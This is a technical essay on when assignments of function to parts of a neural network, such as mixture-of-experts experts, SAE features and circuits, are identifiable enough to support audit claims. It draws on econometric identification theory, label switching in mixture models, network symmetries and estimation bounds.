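# When are internal module assignments in neural networks identifiable enough to support oversight claims?

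## Module assignments, oversight claims and what identifiability means

A module assignment is a statement that a given part of a neural network does a given job, such as that one group of units processes French or that another determines whether the model refuses a request. Most such statements come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their answers. An oversight claim is a conclusion about a system's safety or compliance that an auditor, developer or regulator has to rely on. Some oversight claims are based on module assignments and are only as reliable as those assignments. A module assignment is identifiable if no other assignment would fit the evidence equally well.

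Such claims are in demand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of that kind of evidence.

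A company that sells a chatbot to pharmacies might tell its auditor that "expert 17 handles medical dosage questions, so logging expert 17 logs them all." The first half of that sentence is a module assignment, and the second half is an oversight claim based on it. If the company is right, the auditor can store only the conversations that pass through expert 17, which is a small part of the network. But some dosage advice will go unrecorded if the company is wrong, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the log that anything is missing.

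### Parts of a network and the jobs people give them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the input while the weights stay fixed. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A seed is the number that determines these random choices. Training the same way with another seed produces a network with different weights that often performs about as well.

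Developers design the training process, but training determines how work is divided inside the network, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Researchers can divide the network into pieces and study what each one does, or they can start from a concept and look for the piece that corresponds to it. The obvious pieces, such as neurons, are a poor guide because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

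Most assignments concern experts, features or circuits. An expert is one of several parallel subnetworks in a layer of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, where a router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a direction in the network's activations that an analyst interprets as one property of the input, such as "mentions a drug". Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of features and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Some researchers also assign functions to groups of neurons or weights.

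Experts look like the easiest case, because engineers defined their boundaries and anyone with access to the model can read the router's choices. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the mechanism. The router multiplies the token's activation vector x by a weight matrix to get one score per expert, converts the scores into probabilities g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on, and keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x) over those k experts, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of 64.

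For the pharmacy company, "expert 17" is ambiguous without a layer, because gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, each with its own expert 17. Even when the layer is named, three other experts in that layer also process every token routed to expert 17.

### What the dosage log would need

For the log to be complete, every dosage question has to reach expert 17. The router sends tokens rather than whole questions, so the company must also say how many of a question's tokens have to reach the expert before the question counts as logged. The routing has to hold for wordings nobody tested, such as misspelled drug names or a question in Spanish. The claim that expert 17 "handles" dosage questions also requires that the expert do some of the work of answering them, so that removing it damages the answers. A second competent auditor with the same access should also identify expert 17.

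Expert 17 does not have to be a pure dosage expert, because handling other subjects makes the log longer and more tedious to read but leaves nothing out. This affects how to read the best-known objection to expert assignments, in which Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert has one coherent subject, with medical text as their opening example. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predict its selection and sorted descriptions of those features into about 50 topics. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one topic, while 20 features drawn at random would cover about 17 topics. The average was 11.3 topics in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both "medical conditions" and "electronic components". An auditor could still use that expert to find medical conversations, but would also have to read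 some about electronics.

Dosage tokens that go to other experts are the bigger worry. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six MoE models on text from several domains, including medicine. For each domain, they selected the experts that hold a disproportionate share of the neurons specific to it, on average between 13% and 23% of all experts. On fresh text from the same domain, the selected experts together received only about 27% to 40% of the token-to-expert assignments. Each token produces several assignments, so the share of tokens that reach at least one of these experts may well be higher, and a log triggered by any such contact would then catch more than 27% to 40% of tokens. A log covering only one expert would catch less than one covering the whole group.

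*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from three models that also process images. The top-ranked expert's average share of the routing weight never exceeded half on medical, mathematical or remote-sensing inputs.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It describes experts as performing narrow, specific operations and finds that some, mostly in middle and late layers, come close to being domain experts, including one in OLMoE for patent and legal citations. So a dosage expert could exist in some model, but the company would have to show that this model has one.

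Zhou and colleagues ran a test relevant to "handles", though on neurons spread across experts. They set the top 10% of neurons for a domain to zero. Without the code neurons, all six models scored zero on HumanEval, a programming test. Without the medical neurons, scores on PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research, fell in five models and rose in the sixth, from 14.6% to at least 35%. PubMedQA is multiple choice, so guessing alone keeps the score well above zero, and the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the fact that programming seems to sit in a removable part does not justify assuming that medical work does too.

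### The definition

The vocabulary for uniqueness comes from statistics and economics. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) defines a "structure" S as a complete account of the hidden mechanism behind some data. Each structure implies one probability distribution H(y | S) for the observations y. Two structures S and S* are equivalent if H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y. A parameter is identified if it has the same value in every structure equivalent to the true one.

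*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) developed the theory of identifiability for models with a finite number of parameters. Study notes on that article, titled *Rothenberg (1971)*, define a parameter value α as identifiable if no other value α′ satisfies f(y, α′) = f(y, α) for every possible y, where f is the probability density of the data. This means that any other value must imply a different distribution of the data.

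An equivalence class is the set of all answers that fit the evidence equally well, and an invariant quantity has the same value for every member of the class. Franklin Fisher's encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* gives an example in which the data follow a normal distribution with mean θ₁ − θ₂. If the true values are 5 and 2, then 105 and 102 would produce the same data, as would any other pair in which θ₁ exceeds θ₂ by 3. These pairs form the equivalence class. Their difference is invariant and therefore identifiable, but θ₁ and θ₂ are not identifiable separately. The pair is identifiable "up to" adding the same constant to both numbers, meaning the data determine everything except that constant.

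The same thing happens with experts. If we swap the weights of experts 17 and 40 in one layer, along with their rows in the router, every output of the model stays the same. Statisticians call this label switching. Someone who sees only outputs can therefore identify the experts up to renumbering at best, and can't tell which one is number 17. A statement such as "one expert in this layer receives nine in ten dosage tokens" at least remains true after the swap.

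A weaker property is local identifiability, which means that no equivalent value lies close to the value in question. Rothenberg proved that, under mild conditions, a value is locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular, which roughly means that every small change in the parameters changes the distribution of the data. Exchanging two distinct experts in a network usually moves the weights far from their original values, so a model could be locally identifiable and still have equivalents elsewhere.

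### Why more data may not help

Koopmans and Reiersol put identification before estimation. They assumed that the observer already knows the exact distribution of the data and asked what the observer could then determine. Estimation error arises because real samples are finite. Suppose 170 out of 200 test questions reach expert 17. The estimated rate is 85%, with a margin of about 5 percentage points. With 20,000 questions, the margin would be about half a point. But no amount of data can distinguish 5 and 2 from 105 and 102. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state the general rule that nobody can consistently estimate an unidentified parameter, meaning that no method converges to the true value as the data grow.

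Software may return estimates even when the parameters are not identifiable. In Fisher's article, rounding errors change the coefficients of θ₁ and θ₂ from 1 to 0.99 and 1.01, and ordinary least squares produces separate estimates for both. The only sign of a problem is their variance, which is about 2,500 times that of the estimated difference. Interpretability tools can mislead in a similar way, because an SAE produces a dictionary of features whether or not a different dictionary would work equally well.

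Whether a module assignment is identifiable depends heavily on what counts as evidence. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, writes φ for everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and calls a parameter identified if φ and the model's assumptions determine it. If an auditor can only send prompts and read replies, φ is the behaviour of the network's outputs. An auditor who has the weights can also observe the activations on any prompt, so φ includes both, and the auditor can look up which expert is numbered 17.

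Even full access to a network's weights does not always single out one explanation of its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the statistical idea of identifiability to explanations of networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted standards of validity. In networks small enough to search completely, with every weight known, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. The question "Which part of the network computes the dose?" may have many answers, even though "Which expert did the router select?" has only one in a given file of weights.

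An auditor can sometimes work with an incomplete answer. Lewbel defines the identified set as all the values that cannot be distinguished from the true one using the evidence. If the evidence narrows the dosage expert down to 17, 22 or 40, the auditor can log all three. Adding an assumption just to rule out 22 and 40 would go against Koopmans and Reiersol's warning that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps from simplicity, never from the wish to make some quantity identifiable.

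### Where a different answer can come from

If one team names expert 17 and a second team names expert 40, they may disagree because their models were trained from different random seeds. A different seed changes the starting weights, and the trained router can then route inputs differently. Sometimes only the numbering of the experts changes, but the new model may also divide the work differently, so that none of its experts matches the original expert 17.

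The two teams may instead have studied the same model using SAEs that started from different random weights. A second training run might split the "dosage" feature into "children's doses" and "units of measurement", or produce no such feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an SAE provides a sparse way to rewrite the activations, which does not establish that its features are unique. The pharmacy company can avoid this problem by counting routed tokens directly, since that requires no learned tool, but not if it describes expert 17 in terms of SAE features.

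The result also depends on the analyst's settings, such as which prompts to test, what share of tokens counts as "handling", and whether to count selections or add up routing weights. Each choice can be reasonable and still change the result. Mahale measured this for circuits in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, on the task of finishing a sentence with the right name. Every setting came from a published implementation. Two analyses with different settings led to different statements about the model in 73.2% of pairs. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. Holding the seed fixed lowered the disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it to 59.4%. The seed in that experiment only chose the test prompts, and one small model on one task is not enough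 to establish a general rate. Still, a company that reruns its analysis with ten seeds and gets expert 17 every time may have tested only the setting that affects the result least.

### This model or the next one

An auditor who holds the actual weights can ignore the fact that retraining would have numbered the experts differently, because expert 17 in layer 12 of a particular file is fixed. The training seed therefore doesn't matter, provided that the company really runs the file the auditor examined, but the tool's seed and the analyst's settings still do.

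Anyone who extends the finding to the next model must also account for the training seed. This applies to a regulator who writes "log expert 17" into a standing requirement and to a researcher who concludes that MoE models have dosage experts. Their claims must rest on something that survives retraining, which an expert's number does not.

How much changes from one model to the next depends on how the next model is produced. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive checkpoints, the saved copies of a model during training. In pre-training, the long first phase on general text, the median rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was between 0.842 and 0.939. In post-training, the later phase that shapes a model into an assistant, it was at least 0.997. Between the first and last checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training, the correlation was only 0.337, yet the strength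 of specialisation hardly changed. Two samples of text from the same domain picked out more of the same neurons than samples from different domains did, and the gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points throughout OLMoE's pre-training. The amount of specialisation is therefore a plausible candidate for an invariant, unlike the list of neurons that carry it.

These checkpoints come from single training runs, so they cannot show what would happen with a new seed. They do suggest that if the pharmacy company only fine-tunes its model, expert 17 may well still handle dosage questions, which the auditor can check with a fresh set of them. If the company trains a new model from scratch, the auditor would have to search for a dosage expert again and may not find one.

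## Label switching and other symmetries that leave predictions unchanged

An auditor looking for the dosage expert in a retrained model needs to know whether the new model divides the work differently or has the same experts with different numbers. Statisticians have long faced this question with mixture models, which describe data as coming from several groups when there is no record of which group each observation belongs to.

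### One mixture, two labellings

Suppose 30% of observations come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and 70% from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density of the data is

p(y) = 0.3·N(y; −1, 1) + 0.7·N(y; 2, 1).

Swapping the names "component 1" and "component 2" only changes the order of the two terms, so both labellings have the same likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to the observed data).

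A Bayesian analysis updates a prior distribution over the parameters with the data to get a posterior distribution. If the prior treats the components alike, the posterior gives both labellings equal probability, however large the sample. Component 1 then has mean −1 and weight 0.3 in half of the posterior, and mean 2 and weight 0.7 in the other half. Its average mean is (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 and its average weight is (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5, and component 2 has the same averages. A mixture built from these averages would be a single bell curve centred on 0.5, while the real data have two peaks and an overall mean of 1.1.

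*Dealing with label switching in mixture models* (Stephens, 2000) warns that such averages often give "nonsensical answers". *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) shows the effect on measurements of 1,000 crabs, which Karl Pearson analysed in 1894 because a colleague suspected two subspecies. The posterior had two clear peaks for the group means, but every crab's average probability of belonging to component 1 was close to one half.

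Analysts usually explore a posterior by drawing random samples from it. If the labels never switch, the sampler may be exploring poorly, even though its output looks tidier. Jasra and colleagues ran a popular sampler for 150,000 steps on simulated data with four groups. It found the four means but never left one of the 24 possible labellings. They count this as a failure, because a sampler that can't reach labellings known to exist may also be missing a different explanation of the data.

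### Remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy is an ordering constraint, such as requiring component 1 to have the smaller mean. This works in the example above, but it works badly when the plausible ranges of two means overlap, because sorting then mixes values that belong to different groups. When Jasra and colleagues fitted six components to the velocities of 82 galaxies, the constraint gave fourth and fifth means of 22.2 and 25.6 thousand km/s, while a method they trusted more gave 22.7 and 22.9. They also consider it almost impossible to find a suitable constraint when each component has many parameters, and an expert in a language model has millions of weights and no natural quantity to sort by.

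They trusted a relabelling algorithm more, an approach Stephens helped develop. It starts with a table of each observation's probability of belonging to each component. For every posterior sample, the algorithm picks the ordering of components that best agrees with the table. It then replaces the table with the average over the reordered samples, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. On the crab data, this separated the two groups clearly.

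Jasra and colleagues argue that relabelling is an automatic way to impose a constraint, so it changes the model too. Consistent labels also don't prove that the components are the real groups. For the heights of 454 plants of two types, the relabelling algorithm produced stable components with weights of about 0.80 and 0.20, but the original 1948 analysis estimated the proportion at 0.57. Jasra and colleagues believe the algorithm undid the label switching correctly but the mixture model still gave the wrong answer.

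*Label switching in mixture models*, a page in the manual for the statistics program Stan, lists a cruder workaround, starting every run near the same values. The labels then match because all the runs stay near the same solution.

An analyst can avoid having to label the components by using a label-invariant loss. A loss function measures how bad an answer is, and it is label-invariant if renumbering the components doesn't change the result. One such loss counts the pairs of observations that the analyst wrongly groups together or wrongly separates. To minimise it, the analyst only needs the probability that each pair of observations shares a component. However, this can take a lot of computation, and the analyst can't use it to answer a question about component 1 in particular.

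Analysts can also report the probability that two observations share a component. In the example, this probability is above 99% for observations at 2 and 3 and about 3% for observations at −1 and 2, under either labelling. According to the Stan manual, only inferences like these, which don't depend on the labelling, are sound in such a model. An auditor's claim that two prompts go to the same expert is also independent of the labelling, whereas a claim that a prompt goes to expert 17 is not.

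### Three kinds of non-identifiability

*Mixtures of Experts Models* (Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2018) distinguishes label switching from two other problems, superfluous components and "generic" non-identifiability. In a network, label switching corresponds to renumbering neurons or experts.

A model has superfluous components when it has more components than the data have groups. Someone who fits three components to the two-group example could split the 70% group into parts of 30% and 40% with the same mean, or give the third component zero weight and any mean. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the network counterparts, inactive and redundant neurons. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two neurons compute the same thing, they can divide their outgoing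 weight in any proportion, so an auditor who ablates one of them would measure an arbitrary share of their joint effect.

Generic non-identifiability means that substantively different decompositions fit equally well. Suppose everyone answers two yes-or-no questions. If half the people say yes 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, then 34% of people give no yes answers, 32% give one and 34% give two. A population in which 36% of people say yes 10% of the time and 64% say yes 72.5% of the time would produce the same percentages. The survey provides only two independent percentages for three unknowns (the share of people in one group and each group's rate of yes answers), so surveying more people can't distinguish the two populations.

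Asking each person more questions can narrow the range of solutions that fit the data. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter simulated 250 cases with two trials each and 100 cases with five trials each, so both datasets had 500 trials. The posterior concentrated on the true values, up to label switching, with five trials per case, but spread over a range of solutions with two.

Their other example has two equally large groups with average outcomes of 2 and 1 among women, and 4 and −1 among men. The data fit equally well whether one group goes from 2 to 4 and the other from 1 to −1, or one goes from 2 to −1 and the other from 1 to 4. If the variable were time instead of gender, a third period would show which pairing is correct, because straight lines predict 6 and −3 under the first pairing and −4 and 7 under the second. Similarly, in an audit, a new type of input can resolve an ambiguity that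 more inputs of the old types never would.

In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) constructed networks in which removing any neuron would change the function, yet a continuous range of other weights produced the same outputs. Renumbering and rescaling neurons does not account for all of these alternatives.

### Permutation and rescaling in networks

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings.

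Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) have a further symmetry. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so multiplying z by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Take a neuron that contributes 3·max(0, 2x − 4) to the next layer. Multiplying its incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives 0.3·max(0, 20x − 40). At x = 5, both versions contribute 18, but the neuron's activation is 6 in the original and 60 in the rescaled version. A monitor that flags activations above 10 would flag this input only in the rescaled network, even though both networks behave identically. Rescaling can therefore change the size of an activation or a single weight without changing the network's predictions.

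The available rescalings depend on the activation function. Shahverdi and colleagues note that ReLU allows any positive factor, while tanh, an S-shaped function, allows only a change of sign. GELU, the smooth function used in GPT-2, has no exact rescaling symmetry, but neurons that use it can still swap places.

Swapping experts along with their router rows leaves predictions unchanged, as in the earlier swap of experts 17 and 40. Rastegar (2026) points out in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* that any isolated best solution with K experts therefore has at least K! equivalent copies. Four experts have 24 orderings, and the 32 experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b have about 2.6 × 10³⁵. Adding the same number to every router score also leaves predictions unchanged.

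### What the outputs of a ReLU network reveal

An outsider who can only query a ReLU network may learn a lot about its weights. The function 3·max(0, 2x − 4) has a kink at x = 2, where its slope rises by 6, and the rescaled version has the same kink and slope. An observer can recover the 2 and the 6, but not how the 6 splits into an incoming and an outgoing weight. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that researchers who extract models from their outputs use this idea on a larger scale. They search for the boundaries where neurons switch on, then reconstruct the weights up to permutation and positive scaling.

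Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a network's function determines its weights up to permutation and scaling of hidden neurons. Earlier results covered networks whose layers never get wider, or whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar extended them to every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Each such architecture has an open set of identifiable weights, meaning that small enough changes to those weights leave them identifiable. The number of independent ways to vary the function therefore equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron has one free scaling factor. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

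The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. An architecture with an open set of identifiable weights can also have an open set of non-identifiable weights, even when no neurons are superfluous. The theorem doesn't establish which set training will end in.

Most of these results also assume that the observer knows the function on a whole region of inputs. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) presents tests that work with a finite list of inputs, based on the rank of certain matrices. Passing the sufficient test shows only that the parameters are locally identifiable, up to rescaling.

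An auditor who has the weights does not need to reconstruct them. The theorems are also of limited use for comparing training runs. They concern networks with exactly equal outputs, which two runs with different seeds rarely produce, so comparing such runs requires an approximate method.

### Matching separately trained experts

Matching pairs each expert in one model with the most similar expert in the other. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching makes separately trained MoE models compatible. They measured the loss (the model's average error) along the straight line between two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B. A point on this line is tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B, with t between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at such a point exceeds the same weighted average of the two models' losses.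 If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected.

Without matching, the halfway point may average weights from unrelated experts. The same mistake produced a component mean of 0.5 in the mixture example.

Tran and colleagues first proved that renumbering experts and shifting all router scores by the same amount are the only symmetries of the routing mechanism, under conditions that rule out special cases such as duplicate experts. When the router selects only some experts, the result identifies each expert's behaviour only on inputs that reach it. Its behaviour on other inputs can be anything, so testing expert 17 on text that the router would never send it reveals nothing about what it does in the model.

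Their matching procedure first pairs the experts, then matches the neurons inside each pair. To pair the experts, it computes a cost for every possible pair, using either the distance between their router weights or a comparison of their internal weights that ignores neuron order. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. Taking the closest pair first can give a higher total. Suppose the cost of pairing A1 is 1 with B1 and 2 with B2, while the cost of pairing A2 is 2 with B1 and 9 with B2. Starting with A1 and B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 10, while the other pairing has a total of 4.

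With four experts, the researchers could compare the chosen ordering with all 24 possible orderings. On two image datasets, its average rank was between 2.1 and 4.6, but its barrier was almost as low as the best one. The average excess was at most 3.4% of the gap between the best ordering and no matching. A few orderings evidently did about equally well, so a low barrier does not establish which experts correspond to each other.

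### How much the runs had in common

Tran and colleagues found low-loss paths between matched models in image classifiers and in GPT-2, with 2 to 16 experts. This does not establish that separately trained MoE models have the same experts under different numbers, because the models in each experiment shared the weights of a pretrained network without experts. Each experiment froze those weights and trained only the newly inserted MoE layers. The main experiments inserted only one such layer, at the start of the network. The main text describes the new layers as independently initialised, but an appendix says the models in these experiments started from identical random values. If the appendix is right, each expert in one run began as a copy of the same-numbered expert in the other.

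One of the researchers' own checks shows how much a shared backbone can contribute to a low barrier. They reset an ordinary feedforward layer, the part that the experts replace, in a pretrained model and then fine-tuned it with different seeds. Without any matching, the barrier was at most 0.002 on three text-classification tasks and at most 0.05 on two language-modelling tasks. The researchers caution that a barrier this low may mean only that the models never moved far apart.

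Replacing every feedforward layer with experts is a harder test, though the runs still shared the other pretrained weights. The results were as follows.

| Model and task | Typical loss | Barrier without matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-10, 6 layers | about 0.9 | 0.46–0.52 | 0.05–0.06 |
| GPT-2, One Billion Word | about 3.4 | 3.9–6.2 | 0.57–1.17 |

Matching removed between 70% and 88% of the barrier in GPT-2, so numbering accounts for much of the apparent difference between runs. The remaining barrier is still large. A rise of 0.57 in the loss means the model gives the correct next token about 57% as much probability as before, on a geometric average, and a rise of 1.17 lowers this to about 31%. This barrier could reflect imperfect matching or a real difference in how the runs divide the work, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Models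 trained from scratch with different seeds would share even less.

The Hungarian algorithm returns a complete pairing even when some experts have no counterpart, and a loss barrier does not measure what any expert does. An auditor could test the division of work more directly by giving both models the same dosage questions and recording, for every pair of tokens, whether both tokens go to the same expert in a given layer. The auditor can compare the two models' records without matching any experts, and the records will be identical if the models differ only in labels.

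## When data determine the experts in a mixture

Comparing two trained models can't establish whether the data determined their division of work, because nobody knows what the right division was. Statisticians have studied an easier case, in which they assume that a mixture of experts produced the data and ask how much data it takes to recover those experts. Huy Nguyen, Nhat Ho and their co-authors wrote most of this theory, which mainly shows that a model can predict very well while its individual experts are still poorly determined.

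### The model

In a Gaussian mixture of experts, expert j predicts a number hⱼ(x) from an input x. The router gives each of the k experts a score sⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + cⱼ, with a slope wⱼ and an intercept cⱼ. It selects a set S(x) of K experts and turns their scores into weights with the softmax function:

πⱼ(x) = exp(sⱼ(x)) / Σ exp(sᵢ(x)), summing over the experts i in S(x).

The density of the outcome y is then

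p(y | x) = Σ πⱼ(x)·N(y; hⱼ(x), σ²), again summing over S(x).

Each y is the output of one selected expert, drawn with probability equal to its weight, plus normal noise. The observer sees x and y but not which expert produced y. A model with K = k is called dense because every expert is active on every input.

Suppose a dense model has two experts with scores x and 0. At x = 1 their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If we add 5x + 2 to both scores, they become 8 and 7 at x = 1, but the weights stay the same because the shift multiplies every exponential by the same factor. The shift can vary with the input, as long as it is the same for every expert. An auditor who reads the score of 8 as a strong preference for the first expert would be mistaken, since only the difference of 1 between the scores affects the model.

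Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, proved that the shift and the renumbering of experts are the only parameter changes that leave this dense statistical model's output distribution the same. Tran and colleagues proved the same result for MoE networks under similar conditions. Analysts usually remove the shift by setting one expert's gating slope and intercept to zero.

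### Good predictions from the wrong experts

The theorem assumes the density is known exactly. With finite data, different experts can produce densities that are almost impossible to tell apart.

Suppose the noise has variance 1 and, at some input, the two true experts predict 1.0 and 1.2 with equal weight. In a second model, the experts predict 0.9 with weight 0.2 and 1.15 with weight 0.8. Both models give y the same mean, 1.1, and the same variance, because the second model's router errors compensate for its expert errors. The probability they assign to any range of outcomes differs by at most about 0.0002, so distinguishing them would take millions of observations at this input. Yet the second model's first expert is off by 0.1, half the distance between the true experts, and its weight is off by 30 percentage points.

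The problem gets worse as the experts get closer together. Halving all the distances from 1.1 in this example halves the error in the first expert but reduces the difference between the two densities to about an eighth. The error in the expert is therefore about four times as large relative to the difference in density.

A similar calculation works for k experts, which have k predictions and k − 1 free weights at each input. That is enough for a second set of experts to match the first 2k − 2 moments of the distribution (the mean, the variance and so on). If the experts are about Δ apart, the first mismatch is of order Δ^(2k−1). Dividing this by an expert error of order Δ gives Δ^(2k−2), the factor by which the compensation shrinks the visible error.

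When two experts coincide, the data contain no information about how the router weights them. *Improving Minimax Estimation Rates for Contaminated Mixture of Multinomial Logistic Experts* (2026) describes this for a classifier that combines a pretrained expert with an added one. If the added expert converges to the pretrained one, the model behaves like the pretrained expert alone, whatever weights the router uses.

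### The penalty for similar experts

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, worked out what this means for an analyst who picks the parameters with the highest likelihood. They define the separation Δ as the smallest average distance between the predictions of any two true experts. With n observations, the error in the density shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), however similar the experts are. With all k experts active, the bound on the error in the experts themselves is proportional to

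Δ^−(2k−2) · √(log n / n).

With K ≥ 2 active experts, the exponent becomes −(2K−2), but this bound covers only some parts of the input space. With one active expert, the bound on the selected function has no separation factor. The table shows the consequences for a model with four experts. Its last column ignores the logarithm.

| Routing | Factor in the bound | If Δ halves, the bound grows | Extra data needed to offset this |
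|---|---|---|---|
| All four active | Δ^−6 | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| All four active, in two distant pairs | Δ^−2 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Top-2, on retained regions | Δ^−2 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Top-1, selected function only | none | not at all | none |

The second row applies when the experts form clusters that stay far apart, because the exponent then depends only on the size of the largest cluster. The theorem also assumes that the fitted experts fall into the same clusters, which accurate predictions alone don't guarantee.

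An auditor may care more about the router's weights than about the experts' predictions. In a dense model, the bound for the weights has one more power of the separation Δ than the bound for the predictions. With four experts, halving Δ makes the bound for the weights 128 times looser.

These are all upper bounds, so the true errors may be smaller. Nobody has proved matching lower bounds, which would show that the penalty is unavoidable. In the example with predictions of 1.0 and 1.2, information is lost at one input, but a router and its experts have to fit every input at once, which may rule out some of the alternatives.

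### What the bounds for sparse routing leave open

The bound for Top-K routing divides the inputs into regions where the true router selects the same set of experts for every input, and so does the fitted router. The theorem keeps the regions whose probability is above some threshold and gives no precise result for the rest. A Top-2 model with four experts has 6 possible pairs for each router, and so at most 36 regions. If the threshold is 0.1%, the omitted regions together contain at most 3.6% of inputs.

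This guarantee weakens quickly in larger layers. A router that selects 4 of 32 experts, as in gpt-oss-20b, has 35,960 possible sets and about 1.3 billion possible regions. Even with a threshold of one in a billion, under the general formula, the omitted regions could still contain most of the inputs. Rare inputs may be the ones that matter to an auditor, such as questions about an unusual drug for newborns.

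Lowering the threshold covers more inputs but weakens the guarantee on the regions it adds. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the best compromise for Top-2 routing with similar linear experts. The error over all regions then shrinks like (log n / n)^(1/14) when the separation is fixed. Halving this error takes about 16,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much on a fixed set of retained regions.

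A second gap would remain even if every region were known perfectly, because the theorem matches fitted experts to true experts separately in each region. Fitted expert 17 could correspond to the true dosage expert on questions about adults and to a different expert on questions about children. The claim "Expert 17 handles dosage questions" requires a single matching that holds across all regions. The bounds for dense models provide one, but sparse models would need further conditions, including that each expert is active on enough of the inputs.

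The Top-1 result has a similar limit. With one active expert, each outcome comes from a single normal distribution, so an accurate density estimate gives an accurate estimate of the selected function, even when experts coincide. But if experts 17 and 40 would give the same answer to a dosage question, the selected function is the same whichever one the router picks. The pharmacy company could estimate that function very well and still not know which expert to log.

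### More experts than the truth

The bounds so far assume that the analyst knows the true number of experts. A designer who doesn't know it will often choose too many, and then even a perfectly known density may not determine the router.

*Solving the Ho–Nguyen Conjecture for Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) constructs a four-expert model with exactly the same density as a two-expert model. The construction replaces each of the two true experts with two copies and adds x/4 to the router score of the second copy. This multiplies each original expert's total weight, before normalisation, by 1 + exp(x/4). The factor is the same for both experts, so it cancels when the weights are normalised.

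The two copies of each expert compute the same function, so the way this router divides the pair's combined weight between them does not affect the output. The second copy receives 73% of that weight at x = 4 and 27% at x = −4. An auditor could easily misread this as one copy specialising in large inputs and the other in small ones.

The construction also undermines an earlier proof in *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2023). The paper derives rates for models with too many experts from an inequality stating that the error in the density is at least a positive constant times a measure of the error in the parameters. For the duplicated experts, the density error is zero and the parameter error is 1/1024, so the inequality can't hold for all the models it was meant to cover. Zhang and Zhang propose either measuring error in a way that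 treats equivalent models as equal or restricting the set of models.

Extra experts also create alternatives that nearly match the true model. Suppose a single true expert predicts 2x + 1, and two fitted experts predict 1.99x + 1.1 and 1.99x + 0.9, with router scores 0.1x and −0.1x. As x grows, the router moves weight towards the expert with the higher intercept, which makes up for the slightly low slopes. At x = 1 the average prediction is 2.99997 and the true value is 3, so the average is off by only 0.00003 even though each intercept is off by 0.1.

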